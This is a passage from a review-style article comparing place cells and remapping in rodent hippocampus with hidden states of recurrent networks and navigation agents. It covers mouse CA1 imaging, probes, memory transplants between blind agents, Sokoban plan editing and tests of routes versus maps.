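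A network counts as a false negative for a map only if it passes a behavioural test, such as taking an efficient new route, but lacks place fields or remapping. The LSTM with dense input lacks place fields, but reaching one practised goal is not such a test. These studies therefore show that both kinds of error can arise, but not how common they are. To measure that, researchers would have to sort many agents by their success on unpractised routes before comparing their tuning.

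## Mice and networks compared on one task, and how the two kinds of data differ

Most of the networks described so far did tasks that no recorded rodent had done, so differences in tuning between networks and rodents could come from the task as easily as from the learner. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*. They recorded from the hippocampus of 11 mice as they learned a task, then trained several kinds of network on a simplified version of it.

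### Two tracks that differ in one cue

Each mouse ran on an air-cushioned ball with its head fixed, facing screens that showed a virtual corridor 230 cm long. Near the start, the walls showed one of two patterns for 40 cm. One pattern meant water was available at the nearer of two marked zones further on, and the other meant it was at the farther one. The rest of the corridor, including the two zones and the plain grey stretches around them, looked the same on every trial. To lick only in the right place, a mouse had to learn what the patterns meant and remember which one it had just passed.

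The mice ran about 124 trials a day, with near and far trials in random order. At first they licked everywhere, then mainly at the two zones. Later they stopped licking after receiving water, and finally they licked only at the correct zone. These stages overlapped, and some mice took much longer than others.

The experimenters imaged CA1 through a window in the skull, recording about 4,700 cells per mouse in an average session and following about 4,000 of them across the weeks of training. For every 5 cm of track, they correlated the population's average activity on near trials with its average activity on far trials.

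### The order in which the patterns separated

In the first session, most mice had moderately similar activity in all the grey stretches, as expected if the cells responded mainly to what the mouse saw. By the third session, activity differed much more from one stretch to another. The patterns for near and far trials then separated, first in the grey stretch before the far zone and later in the one before the near zone. By the end of training, many of these patterns were close to orthogonal, with correlations near zero. This order is an average across mice, and a few had clearly different patterns from the beginning.

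The mice may have separated the far stretch first because they had better evidence of the trial type there. A mouse approaching the far zone has just received water at the near zone or not, which reveals the trial type, while a mouse approaching the near zone has only its memory of the wall pattern. The stages of licking fit this explanation. A mouse can stop licking after a reward without remembering the pattern, but it needs that memory to avoid licking at the near zone on far trials.

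In most mice, activity patterns on near and far trials stayed similar at the start and end of the track throughout training, and at the start of the track they became more similar. The type of trial has no bearing on what comes next in those places, because at the start the mouse has not yet seen the wall pattern and at the end it has already passed both zones. The cells therefore came to separate the two kinds of trial mainly where their futures differed, as distinction and compression require.

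A corridor offers only one path. An animal that had memorised two sequences with a common beginning and end would need the same states as an animal with a map, so the recordings do not distinguish between the two. Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, adds that a mouse could probably solve this task without an intact hippocampus. He doubts that the findings would apply to true navigation, such as a pigeon's flight home across a familiar landscape.

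### More splitter cells, but few fields that moved

To describe single cells, Sun and colleagues compared each cell's peak activity $A$ on the two kinds of trial:

$$D=\frac{|A_{\text{near}}-A_{\text{far}}|}{\max(A_{\text{near}},A_{\text{far}})}$$

A cell that peaks at 1.0 on near trials and 0.3 on far trials scores 0.7, and a cell with equal peaks scores 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, which the researchers call arbitrary, the share of splitter cells rose during training while the share of place-like cells fell. Some of the new splitter cells had been silent at first, and others had fired on both kinds of trial and then stopped responding on one. Scores formed a continuum, with many cells between the two types.

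Cells that fired equally strongly on both kinds of trial but in different places remained rare, so the two tracks came to have separate codes mainly because cells switched on or off or changed how strongly they fired. Although the walls hadn't changed, there was much more remapping between the tracks in the last session than in the first.

### New cues and longer corridors

Three of the trained mice then learned four new pairs of wall patterns. They needed 147 trials on average to master a new pair, compared with 483 for the original pair. Activity on the new trials closely matched activity on the old ones everywhere except at the patterns. Sun and colleagues conclude that the mice attached the new patterns to states they had already learned.

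The speed-up is weaker evidence for this than the matching activity. *Sun et al 2023*, the van der Meer Lab's notes on an earlier version of the paper, points out that the mice had also grown used to the apparatus and the procedure, and that the experiment had no control for this. A control group could have first spent as long in the same apparatus on an unrelated task. The sample was also small, and the statistical test treated 11 training periods from the same three mice as independent. Even if the reuse is real, it does not require a map, because a new pattern at the start could trigger an old sequence.

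In another test with three mice, the experimenters occasionally extended the corridor to 330 cm by lengthening the grey stretches. On near trials, cells that normally fired just before the near zone kept firing through the extra stretch. On far trials, the activity moved on to the pattern that normally preceded the far zone, then jumped back when the near zone came into view. Cells that only measured distance travelled should have moved on in both cases. An estimate of which stage of the task the mouse had reached, the kind of inference Sanders and colleagues propose, explains the difference better.

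### Networks trained on the same sequence

Sun and colleagues turned each track into a string of symbols for the networks, with one symbol for every 10 cm of wall and another for water. They trained most of the models to predict the next symbol, then correlated the models' internal activity on near and far trials, as they had for the mice.

| Model | Separate states after training | Separated in the same order as mice |
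|---|---|---|
| Clone-structured graph | Yes | Yes, if the water follows the sight of the zone |
| Recurrent network whose units compete (softmax) | Yes | No |
| Spiking recurrent network with competition and local learning | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network with ReLU or sigmoid units | No | – |
| LSTM | Only with a penalty for correlated activity | – |
| Transformer | Not from prediction alone | – |

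The LSTMs, the transformers and the ReLU and sigmoid networks all predicted the next symbol accurately, but their activity on the two tracks remained highly correlated. The two kinds of competing network reached separate states, but the stretch before the near zone often separated earlier than the stretch before the far zone, or at the same time. Only the clone-structured graph, which gives each observation several copies tied to different contexts, consistently matched the average order in mice.

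The graph's final separation of the two tracks is less surprising than the order in which it separated their parts. Each clone counts as its own unit, so once the graph uses different clones for the two tracks, the patterns are orthogonal by construction. The order depended on where the programmers put the water symbol in the input strings. A mouse sees the zone and tastes the water at the same time, but the model accepts one symbol at a time. The order matched the mice when the water symbol came after the zone symbol, but when the water symbol came first, the stretch before the near zone often separated first. The final graph was the same in both cases.

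van der Meer Lab asks more generally how far the results depend on each model's starting conditions and settings. Sun and colleagues did repeat the simulations many times, but their comparison of the order included only 15 of 42 runs of one competing network, against 18 of 20 for the graph. The other runs presumably never separated enough to be timed. The match is a good reason to take the graph seriously as a model of learning in CA1, but it does not rule out recurrent networks in general.

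The mice and the networks also shared only part of the task. The mice had to decide when to lick and were rewarded with water, whereas the networks passively predicted a string. A network trained to earn the water might have developed different states.

### Why accurate prediction needs so little separation

Sun and colleagues attribute the LSTM's result to its readout, which computes predictions from only certain weighted sums of the hidden activity. When the predictions for the two tracks differ, the hidden states must differ in those sums, but they can otherwise be alike. Similarly, Low and colleagues' network could change most of its activity without changing its position output.

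Three hidden units are enough to illustrate this. Suppose that their activity just before the water symbol is due is (10, 1, 0) on near trials and (10, 0, 1) on far trials. The readout ignores the first unit and computes a score for water from the other two:

$$s=5\,(h_2-h_3),\qquad P(\text{water})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The score is 5 on near trials and −5 on far trials, so the network gives water probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%, respectively. Yet the correlation between the two activity patterns is 0.98, because the large shared activity of the first unit dominates it. An experimenter who saw only the correlation might conclude that the network does not distinguish the tracks.

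A network can predict the next symbol in the grey stretch before the near zone without separating the two strings. After the wall pattern, both strings continue with three grey symbols and the symbol for the zone, and then one of them contains water. A recurrent network must carry a trace of the pattern across these steps, but the trace can be faint. A transformer does not need the trace because it can access the pattern directly. Sun and colleagues found that access to slightly more than the last four symbols was enough.

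Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove how loosely a network's function can constrain its hidden activity. In a linear network with input weights $W_1$ and readout weights $W_2$, any invertible matrix $Q$ can rearrange the hidden activity without affecting the output:

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1$$

They used this freedom to make a network's hidden patterns trace the outline of an elephant when plotted. They also reshaped the activity of a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answers on the training images.

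Noise in the weights removed this freedom in the linear networks, but noisy inputs and the need to generalise did not. For a single hidden unit with input weight $a$ and output weight $b$, the task requires $ab=1$. When the noise and inputs are suitably scaled, small random changes to both weights add an error proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 if both weights are 1 and about 100 if they are 10 and 0.1. In the three-unit example, the first unit contributes nothing to the prediction, but its activity multiplies any error in its readout weight by ten.

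A brain with unreliable synapses may therefore have a reason to reduce shared activity that a network with exact weights lacks. Competition between units could also reduce shared activity. In Sun and colleagues' softmax networks, the activity of all units is positive and adds up to a fixed total, so a unit that is active on both tracks leaves less activity for the units that distinguish the tracks. Neither explanation has been tested in the mice, but under both, an LSTM could encode which track it is on without separating the tracks as CA1 does.

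### Recurrent agents and rats in a plus-maze

*Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* (Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues, Bristol and Oxford, 2025) compared rats with agents that choose their own actions. The rats started from the north or south arm of a plus-shaped maze, with the opposite arm blocked. Under one rule, the reward was always to the rat's right. Under the other, it stayed in the same place in the room, so the correct turn depended on the starting arm.

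The agents learned a version of this task in a small grid world where they could see only the squares around them. An agent with 50 gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, learned both rules. A feedforward agent settled on always turning right, which was correct in three of the four combinations of rule and starting arm. When the experimenters let the agents see the whole maze at once, both kinds of agent learned both rules.

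Pedamonti and colleagues then looked for the directions in population activity that best followed a chosen variable, such as the current rule. In recordings of 612 CA1 neurons, the rule accounted for 37% of the variance, compared with 27% in the recurrent agent. For the rule and the passage of time, the recurrent agent's activity matched the rats' better than the feedforward agent's did. For the difference between correct and incorrect trials, the two agents matched the rats about equally well.

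The feedforward agent's poorer match could reflect its failure to learn the task. A recurrent agent that saw the whole maze is a better control because it learned both rules. It also matched the neural activity less well than the recurrent agent with limited vision, though it matched the rats' movements slightly better. Limited vision therefore seems to have made the agent's activity more like a rat's, which comparing behaviour alone would not have shown.

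These results do not conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. In the three-unit example, the tracks would look almost identical by whole-pattern correlation but completely distinct along the one direction the readout uses.

The match with rats also does not imply a map. The agent only had to remember a cue until it reached the junction. It still did so when the experimenters switched off learning and lengthened the corridor from 4 steps to as many as 32, but it never had to find an unfamiliar route. It also had a separate output for each rule so, unlike the rats, it did not have to infer which rule applied. Pedamonti and colleagues call the comparison "relatively unfair", since animals have to cope with much more than these two tasks.

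### What differs between a recording and a hidden state

Even on a shared task, recordings and hidden states are different kinds of data, and the same word can describe different things in each.

| Rodent data / network data | What "stable" can mean | What "remapped" can mean | A fairer comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample of cells / every unit | The sampled cells kept their fields; others may not have | The sample changed, though it may omit the cells that identify the room | Sample and select units as the experimenters did with cells, and correct for sampling |
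| Spikes or calcium signals / signed, noiseless values | Similar despite noise in animals; possibly an exact repeat in a network | Some apparent change may be noise or missed spikes | Simulate the measurement, and compare changes between rooms with changes between repeat visits |
| Sparse, non-negative firing / an arbitrary basis | Single fields persist in animals; a network may have a stable map without them | Cells switch on or off in animals; a network may shift activity across all its units | Compare distances between whole patterns, or train with non-negative activity and a cost on activity |
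| Continuing synaptic change / fixed weights | The code survived changes in the brain; in a network, nothing could wear it away | Learning, drift or a new context in animals; only new inputs or a new hidden state in a network | Compare within one session, or let the network keep learning |
| A lifetime of memory / a state reset each episode | An old map returned, or the same cues produced it again | A difference from earlier visits in animals; from other episodes in a network | Visit room A, then B, then A again without a reset, and match earlier training |
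| Self-chosen paths / controlled paths | Stable perhaps only along habitual routes | Perhaps a change in speed, heading or route | Give the network the animal's recorded movements, and match visits by route |
| Limited / complete causal access | The tuning persists, but its use is often unknown | The tuning changes, but behaviour may not depend on it | Disturb similar fractions of both, then use full access to test the network's own use of its state |

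### Missing cells and missing spikes

Suppose that five of a network's 256 units identify the room and the rest behave the same in every room. An experimenter who recorded 20 units at random would miss all five, and so report no remapping, about two-thirds of the time. Recording all 256 units in the same network would reveal the remapping.

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, show that recording few neurons also systematically makes brains and models look less alike than they are. Similarity scores often depend on the main directions in which activity varies, and a small sample estimates the weaker directions poorly. Their method partly corrects for this, but it assumes that the strength of successive directions falls off regularly. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*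 (2025) extends the correction to experiments that also present only some of the possible stimuli.

Neither correction removes the bias in how experimenters select cells. Sun and colleagues kept only cells that their software had detected in at least half of the sessions, which is reasonable for following learning but favours persistently active cells. Anyone comparing their mice with a network should apply a similar rule to the network's units.

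Calcium imaging can also miss spikes. According to *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, the chance of detecting a single spike varied considerably between neurons. It was lower in mice bred to produce the fluorescent protein than in mice that received its gene by virus, and lower with the protein GCaMP6f than with a slower variant. Those tests used neurons in the cortex, but Sun and colleagues' mice were also bred to produce GCaMP6f. If a CA1 cell fires three spikes on near trials and one on far trials, its difference score should be about 0.67. If the microscope misses the single spike, the score becomes 1, and a cell that fires less on far trials appears not to fire on them at all.

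Noise, like remapping, lowers correlations. If maps from two visits to the same room correlate at only 0.7, a correlation of 0.7 between two rooms is no evidence of remapping. Unless it has internal noise, a frozen network responds identically to the same inputs from the same starting state, so its repeat visits need different paths and fresh sensory noise.

An LSTM's output can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but the usual score for spatial information contains a logarithm, which is undefined for negative values. Adding a constant can make the values positive, but it changes the score. A unit with activity 1 in a quarter of the room and 0 elsewhere scores 2 bits. Adding 1 to its activity everywhere lowers the score to 0.08 bits, although the field has the same position and shape. Whether a unit passes a threshold on this score can therefore depend on the constant added.

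### Why single neurons may be more informative than single units

A network can spread a place code over many units so that no single unit has a place field. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a brain has less freedom to do this, because firing rates cannot be negative and spikes use energy.

Take two independent quantities, $x$ and $y$, each equally likely to have any value from −1 to 1. One arrangement gives each neuron one quantity, and the other mixes them. In both, each neuron needs just enough constant activity to avoid negative rates:

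$$(x+1,\;\; y+1)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\left(\tfrac{x+y}{\sqrt2}+\sqrt2,\;\; \tfrac{x-y}{\sqrt2}+\sqrt2\right)$$

The distances between patterns are the same in both arrangements, but the average summed squared activity, a simple measure of energy, is about 2.67 for the first and 4.67 for the second. Giving each neuron its own quantity therefore uses much less energy. If activity could be negative, neither arrangement would need the constants and both would use the same amount of energy.

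Simulations support the argument. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) reports that non-negative activity leads single units to specialise in single factors. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), networks with the two constraints developed separate groups of units for what an object was and where it was, while networks without them had units that responded to both. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that non-negativity alone is not enough, since their ReLU networks had no negative activity and still did not separate the tracks.

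Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". An LSTM's basis is also not completely arbitrary. Its gates act on each unit separately, so the same network may not work if its hidden state is rotated. Still, ordinary training does little to make an LSTM concentrate its representation of a place in one unit. The absence of place fields is therefore weaker evidence against a map in an LSTM than it would be in a hippocampus.

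### Changing synapses, earlier experience and chosen paths

Long-term stability is more informative in a mouse than in a frozen network. A mouse's place field that lasts a month has survived continual synaptic change, whereas a frozen network can produce the same field a month later simply because its weights have not changed. The fairer test is to keep training the network in small steps. When Braun and colleagues let a network's weights change among solutions with the same output, a decoder fitted to the first hidden patterns soon failed, much as decoders can fail when place cells drift.

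A mouse also brings earlier experience to each trial, as does a network through its trained weights. Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025), in *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, trained recurrent networks and mice on the same odour-timing task with different early training. Without well-structured early training, both developed rigid strategies and repeated their errors. A mouse and a network could therefore differ because of their training histories, even on the same final task.

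Because animals choose how to move, behaviour can also be mistaken for memory. An expert mouse in Sun and colleagues' task licks before the near zone only on near trials, and it probably slows down there too. Some of the separation in that stretch might reflect these actions instead of the remembered wall pattern. Sun and colleagues excluded moments when a mouse ran slower than 5 cm per second, but this does not equalise the remaining speeds across trial types. The van der Meer Lab suggests checking in each mouse whether changes in the map come before or after changes in behaviour. The networks cannot be used to answer this question because they received the symbols at a constant rate, with no changes in speed and no licking.

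### What an experimenter can change

An experimenter can silence or activate some cells in a mouse, but usually cannot set the activity of the whole hippocampus to a chosen pattern. Most of the evidence about remapping is therefore a correlation between activity and the animal's surroundings or behaviour. Kanitscheider and Fiete list access to every hidden unit among the advantages of studying a trained network. An experimenter can copy the network's complete state in one room, restore it in another and run the same inputs again. Disturbing only as many units as one could in a mouse makes the comparison fair, but it gives up the network's main advantage for testing whether its activity serves as a map.

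## Tests that change the memory or the environment

An experimenter with full access to a network can copy the memory one agent has built up in a building into another agent and watch where the second one goes. The result does not depend on how any unit is tuned. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, used this test and several others to find out whether an agent that learns only to reach goals also builds a map.

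### Reaching a goal without sight

The agents moved through virtual copies of real houses. In each episode, the agent had to reach a point specified relative to its start, such as 5 m north and 2 m west. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal. The agents were blind, with no camera, hearing or touch. Their only sensor gave them their position and heading relative to the start, without noise.

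The agents had to find out where the walls were, but unlike Kanitscheider and Fiete's network, they did not have to localise themselves, which is half of the SLAM problem.

The policy was an LSTM with three layers of 512 units, so its hidden state contained 3,072 numbers. Wijmans and colleagues trained it in 483 buildings, rewarding it for getting closer to the goal and for arriving. They then tested it in 18 houses that it had never entered, where it reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. To measure how direct its paths were, they used a standard score,

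$$\text{SPL}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,\,l_i)}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest path and $l_i$ is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that walks 20 m to a goal 10 m away scores 0.5. The blind agents averaged 62.9%. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, scored 83.0%.

For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues ran a simple program called Bug, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can head for the goal again. At each wall, they gave it the better direction, left or right. It reached every goal but scored only 46% on path efficiency. An agent can therefore reach goals in unfamiliar houses without a map, so path efficiency is more informative than the success rate.

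The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls. They could detect a collision when a forward move changed their position less than usual, and a linear probe of the hidden state identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had ended in a collision. Success fell almost to zero when the researchers limited the agents' memory to the latest observation, and performance improved with longer memory up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 m of travel.

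### Transplanting a memory

A long memory might contain a map or just a record of recent collisions. To investigate, Wijmans and colleagues adapted a 1973 experiment in which Emil Menzel carried a chimpanzee around an enclosure and let it see where food was hidden. Once released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of following Menzel's route.

In the network version, one agent travels from a start S to a target T. A second agent of the same design, the recipient, then starts at S with the first agent's final hidden state as its initial memory and must also reach T. The researchers trained recipients to use such memories, then tested them in new houses, so a recipient's only advance information about a house came from the first agent's single trip.

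The recipients' paths were 85.0% efficient, compared with 62.9% for the agents that supplied the memories. This difference of 22 points overstates the benefit of the memory, however. Recipients never faced the 5% of episodes that the first agent had failed, and those episodes count as zero in the first agent's average. Without them, its efficiency would be about

$$\frac{62.9}{0.951}\approx 66.1\%$$

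The two control groups give a fairer comparison. Recipients in one group started with an empty memory, and those in the other received the hidden state of an untrained LSTM that the researchers had moved along the first agent's path. Recipients with a trained agent's memory beat both groups by 13 points of efficiency and 4 points of success, while the untrained memory was no better than an empty one. An LSTM therefore has to learn to store useful information about a house.

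The memory was just as useful to recipients that started at T and had to return to S. A stored list of actions, such as "forward, forward, left", would not have helped them, because the way back requires different turns in the opposite order. A stored trail of positions would have helped, since the sensor supplied coordinates and the recipient could have followed the trail backwards. The result is therefore good evidence against a memorised sequence of actions but weaker evidence for a map.

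### Shortcuts and forgotten detours

Wijmans and colleagues examined 216 of the first agents' paths by hand and found that 62% included at least one excursion, a stretch that roughly forms a loop. Excursions averaged 8.2 m in length. Recipients with a trained agent's memory left out many more excursions than the control groups did, which accounts for much of their advantage.

An agent given another agent's memory could skip a dead end because it had a map and planned a better route, or because the memory had lost the dead end. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to recover the first agent's earlier positions from its hidden state, and the errors were larger for positions on excursions. They accept that this forgetting partly explains the shortcuts. A memory without the dead ends could be little more than a trimmed route, which would be enough to go from S to T or back, but not to reach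 a room that the first agent had visited on an excursion.

Recipients crossed ground where the first agent had never been, which is the best evidence that the memory held more than a shortened version of that agent's route. In episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, recipients were on average 0.32 m from the nearest point on its path when heading for T and 0.55 m when returning to S. Wijmans and colleagues take this to mean that the memory includes predictions about which unvisited spots are open floor, so that a recipient can cut diagonally across a room.

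These distances are small, though. One forward move covers 0.25 m, so an agent loosely following the old trail could produce a similar average. Wijmans and colleagues give the figures only for recipients with the trained memory, but a recipient with an empty memory would presumably also leave the trail. A harder test would send recipients between two places that the first agent had visited without ever travelling directly from one to the other.

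The transplant also involves a second network with its own training. The result shows that a network can learn to navigate using information in the hidden state, but not that the first agent used that information in the same way. The first agent performed worse when its memory was shortened, which suggests that it did use much of what it had stored.

### Floor plans decoded from memory

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network to draw a floor plan from a blind agent's final hidden state. The network classified each spot within 2.5 m of the agent's path as open or blocked. They scored each plan by dividing the area open in both the plan and the real house by the area open in either. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from an untrained agent's hidden state.

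If the drawing and the real floor have equal areas, an overlap of 32.5% means that about 49% of the predicted floor is correct, compared with about 22% for the untrained memory. The plans were much more accurate than the control, but still far from accurate.

Some of the detail may come from the decoder. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second, parallel wall, as in a corridor. The agent might never have touched that wall, but the decoder's training data included many corridors. Wijmans and colleagues say that both the agent's memory and what the decoder has learned about houses in general are necessary.

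A powerful decoder can add a good deal to what it reads from the hidden state. McMillen and Yilmaz used two probes to find hidden blocks. The more successful probe had 7.06 million parameters for each block colour, more than half as many as the entire model it was probing, while the other had 1,282. Some of the larger probe's extra success came from its own computation. A useful control for the floor plans would be to train the same decoder on a plain list of the positions the agent had visited. If the resulting plans were as good as those decoded from the hidden state, the hidden state might contain only a record of where the agent had been.

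### Agents that can see

Most robots have cameras, but the evidence for maps is weaker in sighted agents. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test with an agent that had a depth camera. The trained memory scored slightly lower than the untrained one on overlap (40.1% against 42.9%), but higher on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked spots (61.8% against 53.1%). The researchers concluded that the test was not convincing either way. A transplant could not resolve this, because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest path, leaving little for a better memory to improve.

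A sighted agent might store only a rough graph of how places connect and get the details from its camera. It might not need a map at all if seeing the next few metres is usually enough to choose a direction.

Other researchers have found some spatial information in sighted agents. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) could decode which nearby locations an agent could reach and how far it was from its start. Masking single critical units greatly changed the agents' behaviour. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a real robot over 262 episodes and found that its memory held elements of the scene's structure and plans for a short way ahead. Like the blind agents, the robot did not have to work out its own position.

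Vision makes mapping harder for a recurrent memory in one respect. A camera shows where things are relative to the robot, and these positions change whenever it moves. If a wall is 2 m ahead and the robot turns left by 90 degrees, the wall is now 2 m to its right. To keep a consistent layout, the memory has to apply the same kind of update to everything it has stored,

$$p' = Rp+t$$

where $p$ is an object's old position relative to the robot, $p'$ is the new one, and $R$ and $t$ are the rotation and shift caused by the robot's movement. A blind agent with coordinates measured from its start avoids this step, since a wall that it hit at (3, 2) stays at (3, 2).

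*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory* tested LSTMs and several other recurrent designs on this kind of update. These networks remembered sequences well but had difficulty combining views from different positions. A modified unit that handles the transformation better improved long-range navigation by 23.5% over existing recurrent networks and by 29.6% over a method that builds an explicit map. An ordinary LSTM may therefore navigate with a camera while keeping a poor record of the layout, which would explain the mixed result with the floor plans.

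### Editing a plan

An experimenter can change one part of an agent's memory instead of replacing all of it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The agent has no built-in model of the game. Each of its three layers stores a vector of 32 numbers for each square of the board.

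Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from a single square's vector whether the agent would later step onto that square, and from which direction. These probes did far better than similar probes trained on the board itself. The predictions for all the squares usually formed a connected route. They also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if it used the time to plan.

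A correct prediction does not show that the agent uses the information, so Bush and colleagues changed it. If $w_k$ is the probe's vector for outcome $k$ and $g$ is the memory for a square, the edit is

$$g \leftarrow g + w_k$$

which makes the memory look more like that of a square with outcome $k$. They designed levels with a short way and a long way to the boxes. Along the short way they added the vector for "never steps here", and on the first square of the long way they added the vector for stepping onto it. In other levels, they used the same method to make the agent push a box the long way round. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the longer way. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The percentages are for edits to each of the three layers:

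| Edit | Vectors from trained probes | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Walk the long way | 94.6 / 90.1 / 98.8 | 33.7 / 29.8 / 27.8 |
| Push a box the long way | 56.2 / 72.7 / 80.6 | 31.5 / 30.9 / 4.1 |

Random vectors, used as a control, also sent the agent the long way in about 30% of the walking levels. Without this control, the 56% success rate for pushing a box would look more impressive than it is. The agent's most informative behaviour came after the first edited square, when it completed the long way even though the experimenters had not marked the rest of the route. An edit that only triggered the next action would not have had this effect.

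*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) notes that simple test levels mostly do not need long-term planning, and evaluates its probes on levels that an agent cannot solve greedily. A larger limitation for navigation is that the agent sees the whole board at every step and does not have to remember its layout, so the edits are evidence of planning but not of mapping.

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, edited the memory of an agent that saw only the 3 by 3 squares around it as it moved through mazes of 10 by 10 squares. Each time it reached the goal, they put it back at the start without resetting its hidden state, and its route became shorter over repeated attempts. In 10,000 unfamiliar mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time.

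Agents typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a route, but only about 50 when Jin and Jia gave them hidden states recorded along the best route. This improvement disappeared when they randomised the components of the hidden state most closely related to the agent's paths, but remained when they randomised all the other components.

The agents clearly used the injected information, but that information may have been a route rather than a map. Jin and Jia had selected the important components by correlating hidden states with pictures of the agent's paths, not with pictures of the maze. An agent that had stored only its best path would score well on that comparison and would also settle quickly after the injection. Moving the start or the goal after the injection would distinguish a stored route from a map. The return trips in the houses were a similar test, although they used the same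 two endpoints.

### New buildings

Wijmans and colleagues showed that a memorised house layout transfers badly. They trained each blind agent in a single house, with coordinates fixed to the house instead of to the agent's start. Each agent reached the goal every time in its own house, by almost exactly the shortest path, but never reached it in other houses. These agents also did none of the wall-following that the other agents relied on.

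This agent needed no memory of the episode, because its position and the goal were enough to determine the best move. However, the comparison combines two changes, since the agent trained in only one house and its coordinates had a fixed meaning that did not hold in other houses. Training an agent in one house with coordinates measured from its starting point would show how much each change contributed.

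Failure in new buildings is good evidence that an agent has memorised its surroundings, but success is much weaker evidence that it has a map. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with a laser scanner on four kinds of computer-generated layout: scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular passages and layouts assembled from tiles. They then tested each policy on 1,000 new maps of each kind. A policy trained only among scattered obstacles succeeded on 99.5% of new maps of that kind but on just 3.3% of mazes, where it usually drove into a wall. A policy trained on all four kinds averaged 91.5%.

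These policies had no recurrent memory and received the last three laser scans and the direction and distance to the goal, so they could not have built a map of the building. The low score on mazes also shows that a new layout of a familiar kind of building is a much weaker test than an unfamiliar kind of building.

To see what memory adds, Jestel and colleagues compared policies with and without a recurrent layer, and others that also received directions from a planner with the full map. On mazes, the results were:

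| Policy | Success on new mazes |
|---|---|
| No recurrent memory | 70.3% |
| Recurrent memory | 81.0% |
| No recurrent memory, with directions from the planner | 98.8% |

The recurrent memory closed a little over a third of the gap between the first policy and the one with the planner. Much of this gain seems to come from remembering dead ends. In a small maze built for a real robot, the robot drove into the same dead end twice and failed when its policy had no memory. With the recurrent policy, it entered that dead end once, looked briefly into another and then drove to the goal. A robot can remember dead ends without storing how the rest of the building connects.

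An agent's memory is easier to detect when the agent has to return somewhere. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* describes agents that searched for food and water in 96-by-96-square arenas while seeing only a 9-by-11 window. The layout was new in each episode, and the weights stayed fixed during the tests. The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches by direct routes. Agents with a feedforward network instead of the recurrent one did significantly worse.

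Direct return is evidence that an agent remembers places, but it does not require a memory of how those places connect. If the agent has stored the position $p$ of a food patch and knows its own position $x$, $p-x$ gives the direction and distance to the food. A maze with few usable passages would be a better test of memory for connections, because the direct line often leads to a wall.

### Blocked paths

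In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) compared stored routes with maps when obstacles move. They built agents by hand to use one or the other, so what each one stores is known. Every day, the agents must cross a grid from home to food, and some of the barriers move overnight.

With one strategy, the agent stores the last action it took at each location on the previous day's path and repeats those actions. This is certain to succeed again if its movements have no noise and nothing has changed, but it fails as soon as a stored action leads into a new barrier. With another strategy, the agent remembers where it has seen barriers and food, estimates how likely those memories are to be out of date, and uses them to plan a path. When a barrier blocks that path, the agent updates its memory and plans again.

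A stored route becomes unreliable quickly as it gets longer. Suppose that barriers fill 30% of the grid and that a tenth of them move each night. Each open square then has a chance of about $0.03/0.70\approx4.3\%$ of being blocked the next day. A path of $n$ squares stays open with a probability of roughly

$$(1-0.043)^n$$

which is about 42% for 20 squares and 7% for 60. The advantage of planning with a map grew with the size and difficulty of the grid, until simple agents that mostly headed towards the food needed more than 20 times as many steps to reach it. This advantage depended on the barriers not moving too much and on the agents having a reasonable estimate of their own position.

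An agent with a stored route may still get past the barrier. Madani and colleagues let their agents switch to another strategy, such as exploring the least visited squares, and an agent that happens to reach a later part of the old path can start following it again. The Bug program gets round obstacles without any memory of the building. Reaching the goal therefore doesn't show that an agent has a map, and an experimenter also needs to see how it got there. A useful version of the test is to let the agent discover the obstacle, return it to the start with its memory intact, and check whether it takes another route before reaching the obstacle again.

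Failure can also be misleading, because an agent may fail even when it has a model of its environment. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) tests a planner with an explicit learned model in a two-room task where the doorway can move after the agent makes its observation but before it acts. The planner succeeded 85.33% of the time, against 45.33% for a competing method, but still failed in about one case in seven.

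### Remapping and behaviour in the same agent

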